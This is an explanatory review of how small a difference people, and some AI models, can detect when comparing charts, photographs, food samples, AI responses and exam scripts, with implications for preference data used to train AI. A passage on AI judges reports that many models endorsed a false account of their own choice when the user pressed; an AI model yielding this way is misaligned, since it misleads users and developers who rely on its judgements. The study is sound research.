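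Kay and Heer also brought the six discarded combinations back into the analysis by treating each JND near the limit as "at least this large". They sorted all 18 combinations into four groups, each at least 1.5 times as precise as the next, and could not distinguish performance in the least precise group from chance. Scatterplots did well for both positive and negative correlations, and their JNDs varied little from person to person. This consistency matters because a chart or an AI draft usually has many readers, and a low average JND is less useful if some of them do far worse than the average.

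Researchers use these thresholds to set the difficulty of new experiments. *Characterizing Visualization Perception with Psychological Phenomena* (2025) took 0.05 to 0.15 as the JND for correlation in scatterplots and kept the correlations of the two most correlated groups of dots in each plot at least 0.1 apart.

### Predicting a threshold from the image

Measuring every chart design separately would take an enormous number of experiments, because the JND can change with the data, the task and small details of the drawing. In *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends*, Reda, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should instead predict what people will see from the image itself. To show how much details matter, they point out that an O is hard to find among Qs, but much easier to find if all the letters are bold.

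A test of the idea on scatterplots used a model of early human vision. The model runs an image through filters that respond to edges at four orientations and several scales, then summarises the responses in about 1,000 numbers, such as the average strength of each filter's response and how strongly different filters respond together. In a highly correlated scatterplot, the dots blur into a slanted streak at the coarser scales, and the numbers reflect the streak's direction and width.

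Reda and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to pick the more correlated of two plots, using only the difference between the two sets of numbers as input. They trained it on 2,000 pairs at each of six correlations, using the true correlations and no human judgements to determine the right answers. They tested it as 100 simulated participants, each of whom compared 400 new pairs per correlation. For a fair comparison with people, they calculated 75% thresholds by the same method for the classifier and for Harrison and colleagues' participants, whose thresholds they recalculated from the original answers.

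At all six correlations, the classifier's average JND fell within or just outside the margin of error of the human average. It shrank as the correlation rose, as it does in people. The simulated participants did not reproduce how much real people differ, so the model predicts only an average viewer's threshold.

This result suggests that researchers could estimate some thresholds without new participants. But Reda and colleagues could check their classifier only because Harrison and colleagues had already tested people, and a match on scatterplots is weak evidence about other tasks. The method also needs correct answers to train on, which software can calculate for correlation but not for essay quality. Even with graded essays, it would need a model of what readers take in from a text, which a model of early vision cannot provide.

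### Damage to photographs

Image compression saves space by discarding detail, and engineers measure JNDs to find how much they can discard before people notice. The usual method is to compress a photograph at many levels and find the mildest level at which people notice a difference from the original. MCL-JCI, a dataset from 2016, contains 50 photographs, each at 100 levels of JPEG compression. According to *JPEG AIC2026* (2026), a later dataset, KonJND-1k, extended the method to 1,008 photographs. Its online participants moved a slider through the levels, with a flicker test to help them spot the change.

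The threshold differs greatly between images. *PC-JND* (2025) cites a study of panoramic images in which the threshold ranged from 30 to 80 on a scale of 100 compression levels, depending on what the image showed. Compression that is invisible in one picture can therefore be obvious in another, and an average threshold would be wrong for both.

At high quality, the differences between images are too slight to see in ordinary viewing, so researchers amplify them. *Fine-Grained HDR Image Quality Assessment From Noticeably Distorted to Very High Fidelity* (2025) describes a method developed for the JPEG standard. Participants compare two compressed versions of the same photograph. The software enlarges them to twice their size and alternates each with the original ten times a second, so that any difference appears as flicker. Participants pick the version that flickers more or answer "not sure".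 In a second comparison, closer to ordinary viewing, they press a button to switch between each version and the original.

The researchers use the picks to calculate how many JNDs of quality each version has lost, on a scale similar to Thurstone's. They applied this method to 100 compressed images, made from five originals with four compression methods at five settings each. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025) describes an earlier dataset that used five originals, five compression methods and ten quality levels. The dataset also included trap questions that paired the original with its most damaged version to catch inattentive participants.

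These experiments treat the original as the best version by definition, but a draft has no original to compare it with. The thresholds are also specific to the test conditions. Someone looking at a single photograph on a web page sees neither flicker nor the original, and will miss damage that participants in these experiments could detect. The equivalent for text would be to highlight every word that differs between two drafts. That would make the differences easy to find, but we would learn little about what the shopkeeper notices when she has to find them herself.

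Engineers would like to replace JNDs measured in human tests with a computed similarity score, which would work if people always stopped noticing differences at the same score. Isoranta, Blåsten and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical framework for perception-driven parameter choice in image denoising*, tried to find such a score for software that removes grain from photographs. Too little smoothing leaves the picture grainy, and too much makes it blurry. The researchers made 22 to 32 versions of each of three photographs, from barely to heavily smoothed. Each version scored at least 0.990 against the next on HaarPSI, a similarity measure on which identical images score 1.

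Volunteers made 1,959 judgements of whether two versions from the same series had the same or different levels of noise. Isoranta and colleagues defined the threshold as the similarity at which half the answers were "same". This differs from a 75% forced-choice JND, so the values can't be compared directly with those for scatterplots.

The threshold was 0.984 for one photograph and 0.956 for another, so a pair that scored 0.97 would mostly look different for the first and the same for the second. The remaining photograph had no measurable threshold, since most answers were "different" even for the most similar pairs. The study concluded that no general rule links the similarity score to the JND. It was a small pilot study, but the problem is likely to be at least as serious for text, where two drafts with the same embedding similarity may differ by a synonym or by a false claim.

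Another weakness of the experiment is that it never showed people two copies of the same image. Isoranta and colleagues suspected that participants enjoyed finding differences and might have hoped to find them. If so, some people would have answered "different" for identical images too, which may partly explain the missing threshold. The same problem can affect any test that asks whether two things are the same instead of using a forced choice. *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness* (2026), for example, asked 150 people whether two lengths, areas, tilts or other simple properties were the same or different, with differences of up to 10%.

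### Images that AI systems make

A search of recent preprints found no experiment that measured a JND between two AI-generated images, meaning how much two versions of a picture from the same system must differ before people can tell which is better. Research on AI-generated images has mostly tested whether people can tell them from real photographs. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), participants classify each image in a sequence of 20 as real or AI-generated. Its introduction cites earlier studies in which people did only slightly better than guessing at this task. But someone who can't tell whether a portrait is a photograph may still see at once that one of two portraits is better lit or has a malformed hand.

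The closest match is research on image compression with neural networks, in which a network reconstructs each picture from a compact code. *Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression* (2025) measured the quality of 50 such images, made from five originals, in JNDs. A network produced every pixel that participants saw, and they could still judge the results on a single scale. This was possible because each image was an attempt to reproduce a known original, whereas a picture generated from a written prompt has no original to match.

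### Thresholds for AI models

If an AI model detected the same differences that people do, developers could use it to measure thresholds without recruiting participants. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, tested 20 models that accept both images and text. They altered photographs in steps, for example by adding a little more blur each time, and gave each model the original with an altered version.

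The researchers asked the model whether there was any noticeable difference between the two images and told it to answer yes or no with an explanation. The model's threshold was the lowest level of distortion at which it answered yes, a separate language model found no contradiction in its explanation, and the tested model also answered yes at the next two levels. For comparison, 12 people did a flicker test, in which the threshold was the lowest level at which they saw the image flicker.

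The table gives the average thresholds for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Distortion levels go up to 50, except for JPEG compression, where they go up to 100. A lower threshold means the person or model responded to a smaller change.

| Distortion | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Brightness | 8.9 | 20.3 | 19.7 | 32.0 |
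| Colour | 4.2 | 9.7 | 8.9 | 22.2 |
| Contrast | 3.4 | 15.0 | 15.6 | 25.7 |
| Noise | 2.2 | 7.8 | 8.7 | 15.7 |
| JPEG compression | 52.7 | 41.3 | 44.4 | 98.2 |

GPT-4o matched people on blur, needed more than four times as much change in contrast to notice a difference, and detected JPEG compression at lower levels than people did. No single conversion factor would therefore turn its thresholds into human ones. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones may well do better, but comparing them with people would involve the same problems.

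People and models did different tasks, which complicates comparing their thresholds. The flicker test helps people by making a small change visible as movement, while the models received two still images and a question. The models' thresholds also depend on the question. Naming the type of distortion to look for lowered thresholds by an average of 38% for blur and 68% for banding (visible steps in what should be a smooth gradient) across the four models examined. Some of the smaller models gave invalid responses more than 80% of the time, which raised their thresholds. A high threshold may therefore mean that a model could not produce a usable answer, even if it had detected the change.

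The models' answers also lacked the smooth rise of a human psychometric function. Some models' answers changed many times within a small range of distortion levels and then stayed the same over a wide range. Chen and colleagues required a yes at consecutive levels to deal with this instability, but a threshold is less informative when the answers around it are erratic.

Reda and colleagues' classifier, by contrast, matched human thresholds closely, but it used a model of human vision and had one narrow task. A general-purpose AI model has a different visual system and purpose, so its thresholds describe the model's own perception. Developers would need to check them against human thresholds for each type of distortion before using them to predict what people will notice.

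### When drafts differ in several ways

In most of these experiments, the researcher varied one property in known steps, and it was clear which of two items had more of it. Under those conditions, JNDs can be measured even for complex images, and for correlation they roughly follow Weber's law. Rensink and Baldridge defend their method on the grounds that a scatterplot can be complex as long as people are judging one simple quantity. The method would be hard to extend to two drafts from an AI system, which usually differ in several qualities at once.

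Suppose researchers had measured the shopkeeper's JNDs for clarity and liveliness separately, and one flask description is one JND better than another on both. If she gives the two properties equal weight and her errors about them are independent, she will prefer the better description about 83% of the time, compared with 75% for a one-JND advantage in a single property. If instead one description is one JND clearer and the other is one JND livelier, the advantages cancel and she will pick each half the time, as she would if they were identical.

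If asked which draft was clearer, she could still answer correctly 75% of the time. A reader who cared twice as much about clarity as about liveliness would not choose the two drafts equally often, even if her JNDs were the same as the shopkeeper's. To predict choices between real drafts, researchers would therefore need to know how much each reader values each property as well as how small a difference she can notice.

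## Experiments with identical and swapped options

Experimenters can make two options equally good by offering people two copies of the same thing. Most people still state a preference, so a preference between two drafts is not, by itself, good evidence that the reader noticed a difference.

### Placebo pairs

Food companies often want to know whether customers prefer a new recipe to the old one. In a paired preference test, a taster tries a sample of each and says which she prefers, usually with the option of answering "no preference". Researchers can add a second pair, called a placebo pair, in which both samples are the same product. The taster answers the same question about both pairs and doesn't know that the samples in one of them are identical.

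Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave pairs of identical samples to more than 2,000 consumers, using potato chips in most of the experiments. When the answer sheet had one "no preference" option, about 30% of people chose it, and about 70% reported preferring one of the identical chips. Listing the option first, second or third made no significant difference. In earlier research, only 20% chose "no preference", and the rest divided equally between the two samples.

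Other studies have found much the same. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, tested chips, orange juice and chocolate chip cookies, and most consumers reported preferences between identical samples, which the researchers call false preferences. Lam, King and colleagues, in *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, gave 90 consumers three kinds of test that mixed matching and different samples of chips and fruit drinks. Fewer than 30% chose "no preference" in any of the tests.

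A few of these preferences may be real, because two chips from the same bag are not perfectly identical. But differences between chips can't explain why the results depend so much on the form of the question. When Jeon and colleagues offered two or three versions of "no preference", the share of people who chose one of them rose to as much as 60%. Random ticking would produce a similar pattern, because "no preference" makes up one of three boxes (33%), two of four (50%) or three of five (60%). Random ticking can't be the whole explanation, since Korean consumers chose "no preference" less often than Americans did on the same kind of sheet.

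Researchers found fewer false preferences when they had people rate each sample on a scale and inferred the preference from the two ratings. Kim and colleagues found the fewest with a six-point scale, which they attributed to its small number of categories. Two ratings are more likely to match on a short scale, so some of the apparent improvement comes from recording less detail.

Kim and colleagues used the placebo pair to measure a test's "hidden demand characteristics", the cues that suggest to participants what the experimenter expects of them. For example, asking which of two samples is better implies that one of them is. Some researchers use the placebo pair to screen out everyone who states a preference between identical samples, which often leaves only 20% to 35% of the original group, according to *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*. That study reversed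 the cues with unusual instructions and questions, and 80% to 90% of its participants passed the screening. Most people who report false preferences therefore seem able to recognise a tie when the test makes it an acceptable answer.

Reversing the cues may make people feel free to report a tie even when they have a weak but real preference. A forced choice avoids this but makes people pick an option when they have no preference. If a developer's interface requires the shopkeeper to choose a draft, the developer can't tell from her choice whether she preferred it.

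Lam and colleagues found that individual consumers were inconsistent. Even those who gave consistent answers within one kind of test often gave different ones in another. As a group, however, consumers preferred the saltier chips and the sweeter drink in all three kinds of test, even though the drinks differed by only one percentage point of sugar (8% and 7%). The researchers concluded that companies should combine many answers when products differ only slightly.

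### The identicality norm

If most people state a preference between two identical samples, researchers shouldn't assume that people without a preference will say so when the samples differ. Daniel and John Ennis proposed in 2012 that researchers instead measure how often people state a preference between identical samples of a given type of product, a share they called the identicality norm. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) describes how to use this norm as a baseline for judging real pairs.

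Suppose a company plans to cut the salt in its chips and wants to know whether customers will care. The table gives invented results from 200 tasters for three reduced-salt recipes, along with a norm from identical chips.

| Pair | Prefer the first | No preference | Prefer the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical chips (the norm) | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Original and recipe X | 36% | 29% | 35% |
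| Original and recipe Y | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Original and recipe Z | 45% | 10% | 45% |

Tasters' answers for recipe X are almost the same as they would be for a copy of the original, so there is no sign that customers care about the difference, even though 71% stated a preference. People clearly like recipe Y less than the original. Tasters who chose a side split equally between recipe Z and the original, but only 10% chose "no preference", compared with the 30% expected for an identical copy. With 200 tasters, a gap that large would almost never occur by chance. Probably some customers prefer the original and about as many prefer recipe Z.

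The norm can therefore distinguish a lack of preference from a split in tastes, which Thurstone's formula treats alike. It needs only one answer from each person, unlike the method of asking the same people twice.

Christensen and colleagues found that the original statistical test gives too many false alarms unless the norm comes from a very large sample, because the test treats the norm as exact. If 200 people taste the identical chips and another 200 taste two different chips that nobody has a preference between, both sets of answers vary by chance, so a test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time will give one about 22% of the time. If 2,000 people taste the identical chips, the rate falls to about 7%. Christensen and colleagues compared five tests and identified two that work well with ordinary sample sizes.

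The norm also varies by product category, so one for chips would be of little use for product descriptions, and an experiment that used identical pairs of AI texts as a control would need its own. Readers, unlike tasters, can also compare the two copies side by side. Many would notice that the words are the same, and their answers would then reflect how people respond to an odd question rather than to a tie.

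### Position, and the reasons people give

Position often influences people's choices between identical things. The best-known example is in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Under the guise of a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people favoured the rightmost, choosing it almost four times as often as the leftmost.

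No one mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have had an effect, almost everyone denied it, often with a worried glance. The researchers had found the effect by accident, after failing to influence choices by changing the smell of the garments. In a similar survey, 378 people chose among four nightgowns that did differ, and they too favoured the one on the right, so the effect is evidently not limited to identical items.

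Later research has confirmed that position matters but has not found a general preference for the right:

- *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation* (2006) reports a series of experiments on equally valued objects in which the preference for the rightmost appeared only in one specific spatial arrangement.
- Christenfeld (1995), in *Choices from Identical Options*, found that people avoid the ends of a row. When a supermarket shelf had four rows of the same product, 71% of purchases came from the middle two, where 50% would be expected by chance. People did the same with toilet stalls and boxes on a questionnaire. When they chose between equally long routes through mazes, on maps or across a campus, they avoided the middle and most often took the last one.
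- Rodway, Schepman and Lambert (2012), in *Preferring the One in the Middle*, offered people five identical pairs of socks in a vertical line and found that they preferred the centre.
- Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues, in *Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences*, had people taste between two and five wines in sequence and then choose the best. The first wine had a large advantage. A blog post, *Wine Tasting and the Serial Position Effect*, describes what appears to be the same experiment and reports that every glass contained the same wine.

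Researchers disagree about why people prefer the middle option. People may look there more, or the middle may be easier to reach. Rodway, Schepman and Thoma (2016), in *Reachability Does Not Explain the Middle Preference*, argue that people assume the best items are in the middle, like the star of a stage show, and rely on this belief when they have little else to go on. They reanalysed an experiment in which people chose from three faces or three paintings. When all three were attractive, 44 of 97 people chose the middle one. When all three were unattractive, 45 of 96 chose the one on the right and 28 chose the middle one. Ease of reach is a poor explanation for this difference.

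If these results carry over to text, the shopkeeper's pick of the third of four drafts might have depended partly on its place on the screen. Even a modest position bias can matter when the drafts are close. Suppose readers shown two identical drafts pick the one on the right 60% of the time. Suppose they then compare two different drafts, one better by 0.1σ, a gap at which unbiased readers would pick the better draft 53% of the time. In Thurstone's model, the biased readers will pick the better draft 63% of the time when it is on the right and 43% of the time when it is on the left. If the better draft is always on the left, most picks will be wrong, and collecting more picks will make the wrong answer look more certain. If each draft appears equally often on each side, readers will pick the better one 53% of the time on average, the same as without the bias.

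If readers' explanations resemble those of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, they won't reveal the bias either. In another of their experiments, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. They read it either in full or without a description of the baby's messy crib, a description of the baby, or both. Average ratings of the passage's emotional impact differed by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale across the versions. Yet 86% of those who had read about the crib believed that the description had increased the impact.

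The texts were nearly identical and their effects did not measurably differ, but readers were still confident that the extra lines had mattered. Different students rated each version, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that students may have felt the experimenter expected them to report an influence, and that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

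Philosophers still dispute what the stockings study shows about self-knowledge. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the study should not be read as evidence against introspection. On this view, introspection would give people access to the process of deciding, whereas the position of the stockings was a cause of that process. People explain their choices afterwards using reasoning and memory. Even if that is right, a shopper's account of why she chose a pair is poor evidence that she saw a difference in quality.

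### Swapped choices

In a swap experiment, a person picks one of two different options, and the experimenter secretly replaces it with the other and asks the person to explain the choice. The psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues did this in 2005 with pairs of faces. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In the rest, they often gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they had not made. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

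The effect is weaker for opinions people already hold. According to Wu, when researchers reversed people's answers to moral and political questions, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes. Swaps can also have lasting effects. In later experiments, people went on to favour faces they wrongly believed they had chosen, and reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote.

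Wu tested whether the same would happen with AI responses. He recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants, and gave each of them 20 pairs of responses. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic that records which of two responses an annotator preferred. Developers use such records to train AI models to produce responses people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each response was between 50 and 500 characters long, and Wu left out pairs with nearly identical wording.

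Participants read a conversation, saw both responses side by side and picked the better one. For half the pairs, a new page appeared after 0.8 seconds. It showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. In four of the 20 pairs, the page showed the response the person had rejected.

Participants reported 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants reported none of their four. One participant compared two answers about why Lucifer is known as the morning star and chose the one that linked the name to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

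Such cases were a minority. Wu used several language models to sort the written reasons by which response they matched, then checked the results by hand.

| Content of the written reason | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported that the response was the wrong one | 18 | 9% |
| Matched the response the person had picked | 69 | 34.5% |
| Matched the response the person had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

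Only about a fifth of the reasons clearly defended a text that the person had not chosen, while more than a third described the original pick. Wu interprets these descriptions as an implicit memory of the choice, or even implicit detection of the swap. A simpler explanation is that these participants wrote down the reason they already had in mind and barely looked at the new page. If so, they never compared the two texts and had no opportunity to miss a difference.

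### What an unreported swap means

Wu's participants saw the two responses together only before the swap. Afterwards they saw one response alone, so to notice the change they had to remember the other text well enough to recognise that it was missing. The 91% therefore doesn't show that people couldn't tell the responses apart. Anyone who saw the two answers about Lucifer side by side would know that they differed. The experiment also didn't vary how much the responses differed, so it can't show how small a difference must be before people miss it, and it doesn't measure a JND for either difference detection or quality discrimination.

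Participants who didn't report a swap may have forgotten which response they had picked, although the texts were short and the delay was under a second. They may not have reread the text, since the heading had already told them what it was. They may also have noticed something odd but trusted the page over their own memory. Wu describes the result as consistent with a setting in which people tend to trust what the website tells them. Participants also needed an approval rate of at least 95% to take part, which may have made some reluctant to complain.

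Wu's way of counting detections also favoured a high rate of misses. A swap counted as detected only if the participant explicitly said that the response was not the one she had picked, so merely criticising the response counted as a miss. Eleven people reported at least one swap, and nine others described the swapping only in a questionnaire at the end. Some of those nine may have noticed at the time and kept quiet, while others may have worked it out only when asked.

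Research on other kinds of choice raises the same doubt. Wu cites a 2025 study by Grassi and colleagues that measured pupil size and found signs that some people who don't report a swap have still registered it. Wu replies that this makes no difference to developers, because annotation platforms collect picks rather than pupil measurements, and a person who notices an error but doesn't object leaves the same faulty record as one who never noticed.

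The reply is sound if the record is faulty, but in ordinary annotation the platform saves the pick when the person clicks, and nobody swaps the responses afterwards. Wu's participants had also made their picks before the swap. Their failure to object shows that they would be unlikely to catch a software error that reversed their answers, but it doesn't show that the original picks were arbitrary. To find out, researchers would need to show people the same pairs again later and count how often they changed their minds. Wu lists this as future work.

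Another objection is that participants were going along with what the experiment seemed to demand. Wu rejects this, citing a 2024 study of choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people by Remington and colleagues. But a different experiment can't rule this out here, and Wu himself notes that having to write a reason may have pressed participants to produce an answer regardless. He adds that it may instead have made them engage more deeply and so notice more swaps. Most annotation tasks require no written reason, and many show both responses throughout, so he expects that the rate of missed swaps may differ in practice.

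The participants' original picks are more informative about how hard the responses were to compare. They matched the dataset's existing labels 56.1% of the time, only six points above chance. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the dataset's annotators about 63% of the time.

Each person could have been right more than 56% of the time even though they agreed in only 56% of cases, because the labels contain errors too. If every pair has a better response, and the original annotator and Wu's participant each pick it 67.5% of the time with independent errors, they will both be right in 46% of cases and both wrong in 11%, so they will agree in about 56%. In Thurstone's model, 67.5% corresponds to a gap of 0.64σ, about two-thirds of a JND. This estimate is rough, and it would be lower if some pairs were much easier than others. Differences in taste would also reduce agreement, even if everyone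 had firm preferences, and so would careless answers. Still, the 56% agreement suggests that people found many of these pairs hard to judge even though the responses were visibly different.

### Swaps with AI judges

Developers sometimes use AI models instead of people to compare responses, so Wu ran a version of the experiment on 15 models released in 2024 and 2025. Each model picked the better of two responses and gave its reasons. Wu then replied as though it had picked the other one, and asked what made that response stronger. The model's first answer stayed in the conversation, so it could have checked which response it had picked.

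Nine models accepted the false account in no more than 1.5% of cases, and the other six did so in 4% to 33%. Some models' results changed sharply when the first answer contained only the pick, without reasons. DeepSeek-R1, for example, went from accepting 1.5% of the false accounts to 51.7%, while six models still caught nearly all of them. Wu concludes that some models detect the error by comparing the false account with the reasons in their earlier answer, while others go back to the original responses. Even models that reliably corrected a calmly stated mistake usually gave in when Wu told them he thought the other response was much better and asked them to reconsider. Among the 13 models he properly tested this way, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%.

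Wu also reports that models accepted the false account more often when their first preference was weak, but he didn't measure how strongly a model preferred its pick. He called a preference "strong" if it matched the dataset's label and "weak" if it did not. A model could be sure of a pick that the original annotator disagreed with, and Wu's human participants agreed with the labels only 56.1% of the time, so a mismatch is poor evidence that two responses were close. The finding is therefore only weak evidence that close pairs are the easiest to reverse.

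## Examiners and reviewers judging essays and research proposals

Wu's participants compared responses whose quality nobody had measured separately, so he could not tell how much any two differed. School examinations partly solve this problem because an examiner gives each script (one student's answers to one paper) a total mark before anyone compares it with another. The difference between two scripts' marks can serve as a measure of the quality gap. Researchers can hide the marks, show both scripts to other examiners and count how often they pick the one with the higher mark.

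### Scripts a few marks apart

In England, senior examiners meet after the marking to decide the lowest mark that earns each grade. They read scripts near the likely boundary and look for a "zone" of marks on which they disagree. Everyone accepts that work above the zone deserves the higher grade and work below it does not. Gill and Bramley (2008) pointed out in *How accurate are examiners’ judgments of script quality?* that a narrow zone implies examiners can detect small differences in quality. If they all agree that a script with 72 marks deserves an A and one with 68 does not, they can apparently tell apart scripts that differ by 4 marks, although the marks are visible on the scripts at these meetings.

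Gill and Bramley removed the marks from scripts for two A-level papers, which students in England take at about 18. One was an essay-based History paper, whose zone implied that a difference of 3 marks was enough, and the other was a Physics paper, whose zone implied 6. Six experienced examiners in History and five in Physics compared pairs of scripts that differed by 2 to 16 marks. For each pair, they graded both scripts, chose the better one overall, with no ties allowed, and rated their confidence in each judgement. No examiner saw the same script twice.

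The Physics examiners picked the script with the higher mark in 77.8% of 450 pairs, and the History examiners did so in 66.1% of 413. The table shows how accuracy changed with the difference in marks. Its Physics figures are calculated from the curve that Gill and Bramley fitted to the picks. For a difference of 6 marks, the curve gives 78%, while the examiners achieved 80%.

| Difference in marks | History, as measured | Physics, from the fitted curve |
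|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 64% |
| 4 | 75% | 71% |
| 12 | 60% | 91% |
| 16 | 86% | 96% |

In Physics, accuracy rose fairly steadily with the difference in marks. In History, it jumped between differences of 2 and 4 marks, fell at each step up to 12 marks, and then rose again. Gill and Bramley called this pattern inexplicable. Chance may account for some of it, since the design allowed only about 25 pairs at each of the three widest differences. The 60% accuracy at 12 marks therefore has a margin of error of nearly 20 points either way. Even so, a smooth curve fitted the History judgements poorly.

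The JND in Physics was about 5 marks, the difference at which the fitted curve reaches 75% correct. A grade at this level covered 7 marks, so a senior examiner comparing scripts from two students most of a grade apart would still choose the wrong one a quarter of the time. In History, each extra mark raised the odds of a correct pick by about 8%. At that rate, the odds would reach 3 to 1, the equivalent of 75% correct, at a difference of 14 marks, or two grades. The History curve fitted badly, so the 14-mark figure is only a rough estimate.

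Marks are also a less exact standard than Weber's balance. Examiners mark essays less consistently than short answers, so the History script with the higher mark was not always the better one. As with the labels in Wu's data, errors in the marks make the examiners look less accurate than they are. If the marks put two close scripts in the right order 60% of the time, an examiner who independently picks the better one 75% of the time will match them in only 55% of cases. Gill and Bramley looked for this effect in an earlier study, in which examiners ranked scripts. When they replaced the original marks for one paper with new ones from a single principal examiner, the share of pairs that the rankings and the marks put in the same order hardly changed. Unreliable marking may explain some of the low accuracy in History, but probably not all of it.

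In other studies that Gill and Bramley review, examiners were even worse at telling apart scripts with similar marks. When they compared scripts in English, business studies and geography that were at most 4 marks apart, they did only slightly better than chance.

### Ranking without grading

The same examiners were much worse at assigning grades, giving a script its official grade 38.7% of the time in History and 24.9% in Physics. Random choice would be right about 17% of the time among six grades and 50% of the time between two scripts, so the advantage of comparison is smaller than the raw percentages suggest.

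One Physics examiner gave the official grade to only 6% of scripts but picked the higher-marked script in 87% of pairs. Consistent harshness would produce this pattern, because it lowers the grades of both scripts equally and leaves their order unchanged. The examiners in the study did often give grades below the official ones. Someone can therefore be good at judging which of two drafts is better but poor at judging whether either is good enough to use.

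Gill and Bramley concluded that examiners' skills would be better used for comparing scripts than for grading them. Gill's later paper, *The concurrent validity of Comparative Judgement outcomes compared with marks* (2022), complicates that conclusion. He reanalysed 20 sets of data in which examiners had compared exam scripts. For each pair of scripts, he had two verdicts on which student had done better, one from an examiner who compared the scripts directly and one from the original marks. He tested both against the same students' marks on other papers in the same qualification, which neither verdict had influenced.

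The original marks agreed better with the other papers than the direct comparisons did in 16 of the 20 sets. In one set of English Language scripts, for example, the correlation was 0.74 for the marks and 0.63 for the comparisons. Gill suggests that examiners may reward different skills when they compare whole scripts, or that a single comparison may be less accurate. Either way, he attributes the success of comparative methods to the large number of quick judgements they combine. A marker works through a script question by question with a mark scheme, so it makes sense that the total contains more information than one overall impression. A single reader choosing between two essays has no mark scheme and no other judgements to average with her own.

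### What confidence reveals

Examiners had some idea of when they were right. The table gives the share of correct picks at each level of confidence.

| Confidence in the pick | History | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| Not confident | 48% | 70% |
| Fairly confident | 61% | 73% |
| Very confident | 75% | 88% |

The Physics examiners were right 70% of the time even when they were not confident. Peirce and Jastrow had found a similar pattern with weights. If the examiners could have answered "no difference", they might have done so for many of these pairs, and the information in those picks would have been lost. The History examiners were right 48% of the time when they were not confident, but this figure is less informative because they seldom said they were not confident.

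Even when History examiners were very confident, their judgements disagreed with the marks in a quarter of pairs. When Physics examiners were not confident, a larger difference in marks barely improved their accuracy. Gill and Bramley suggest that some scripts may be hard to judge for reasons unrelated to their marks, and that grading meetings might do better to avoid them.

### Measuring a threshold and a bias together

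Exam boards have a practical reason to compare scripts in pairs. Each year's paper differs a little in difficulty from the last, and the boards have to allow for this when they set grades. In a method called simplified pairs, examiners receive one script from each of two papers, with the marks hidden, and pick the one that shows better work. Each script appears in only one pair. Researchers then fit a logistic curve, which has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model:

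P(pick the script from paper 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b·d)))

Here d is the mark of the paper 2 script minus the mark of the paper 1 script, and a and b are numbers estimated from the picks. The curve is a psychometric function for whole documents. Examiners are evenly split when d = −a/b, so the two scripts seem equally good to them at that difference in marks. The JND is 1.1/b marks, because increasing d by that amount raises the odds from even to 3 to 1.

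Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2. Examiners are evenly split when the paper 2 script has 5 marks fewer, so they regard paper 2 as 5 marks harder. The JND is 5.5 marks, so they prefer the paper 2 script 75% of the time when it has half a mark more than the other.

Researchers tested the method on papers whose difference in difficulty they already knew, because thousands of students had taken both. In mathematics, they split one exam for 16-year-olds into two halves of 50 marks. In science, they used two chemistry papers of 60 marks with different content. Six mathematics examiners and five science examiners each compared 50 pairs.

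| | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| How much harder the second paper was, from students' marks | 5.0 marks | 5.4 marks |
| How much harder it was, from examiners' picks | 3.4 marks | −1.3 marks |
| Margin of error for the picks | 2.4 to 4.3 | −3.3 to 0.7 |
| Correlation between each examiner's picks and the difference in marks | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.42 to 0.67 |

The mathematics examiners came fairly close. All six treated the second half as harder, but their combined estimate of the difference was too small, and the true figure lies outside its margin of error. The science examiners treated the harder paper as slightly easier, although their estimate is also compatible with no difference.

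The science examiners' choices followed the marks reasonably well, about as well as in earlier studies of English literature. The curve relating their choices to the difference in marks had a sensible slope but was centred in the wrong place. For example, a student who scored 2 marks fewer on the harder chemistry paper than another scored on the easier one did better by more than 3 marks once difficulty is allowed for, but the examiners would have preferred the other student's script more often than not. They would have made the same mistake with every pair whose difference in marks fell within a band nearly 7 marks wide. Asking more examiners of the same kind would only have made the wrong answer look more certain, as happens when the better of two drafts is always on the side of the screen that judges favour less.

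One science examiner had by far the steepest curve. With one exception, the examiner preferred the script from the second paper when it had at least 4 marks more, and the other script when it did not. The researchers suspected that the examiner was re-marking the scripts and always assuming the second paper was 4 marks easier, but it was more than 5 marks harder. This examiner was the most consistent judge in the group but also one of the most biased, so a small JND does not prove good judgement.

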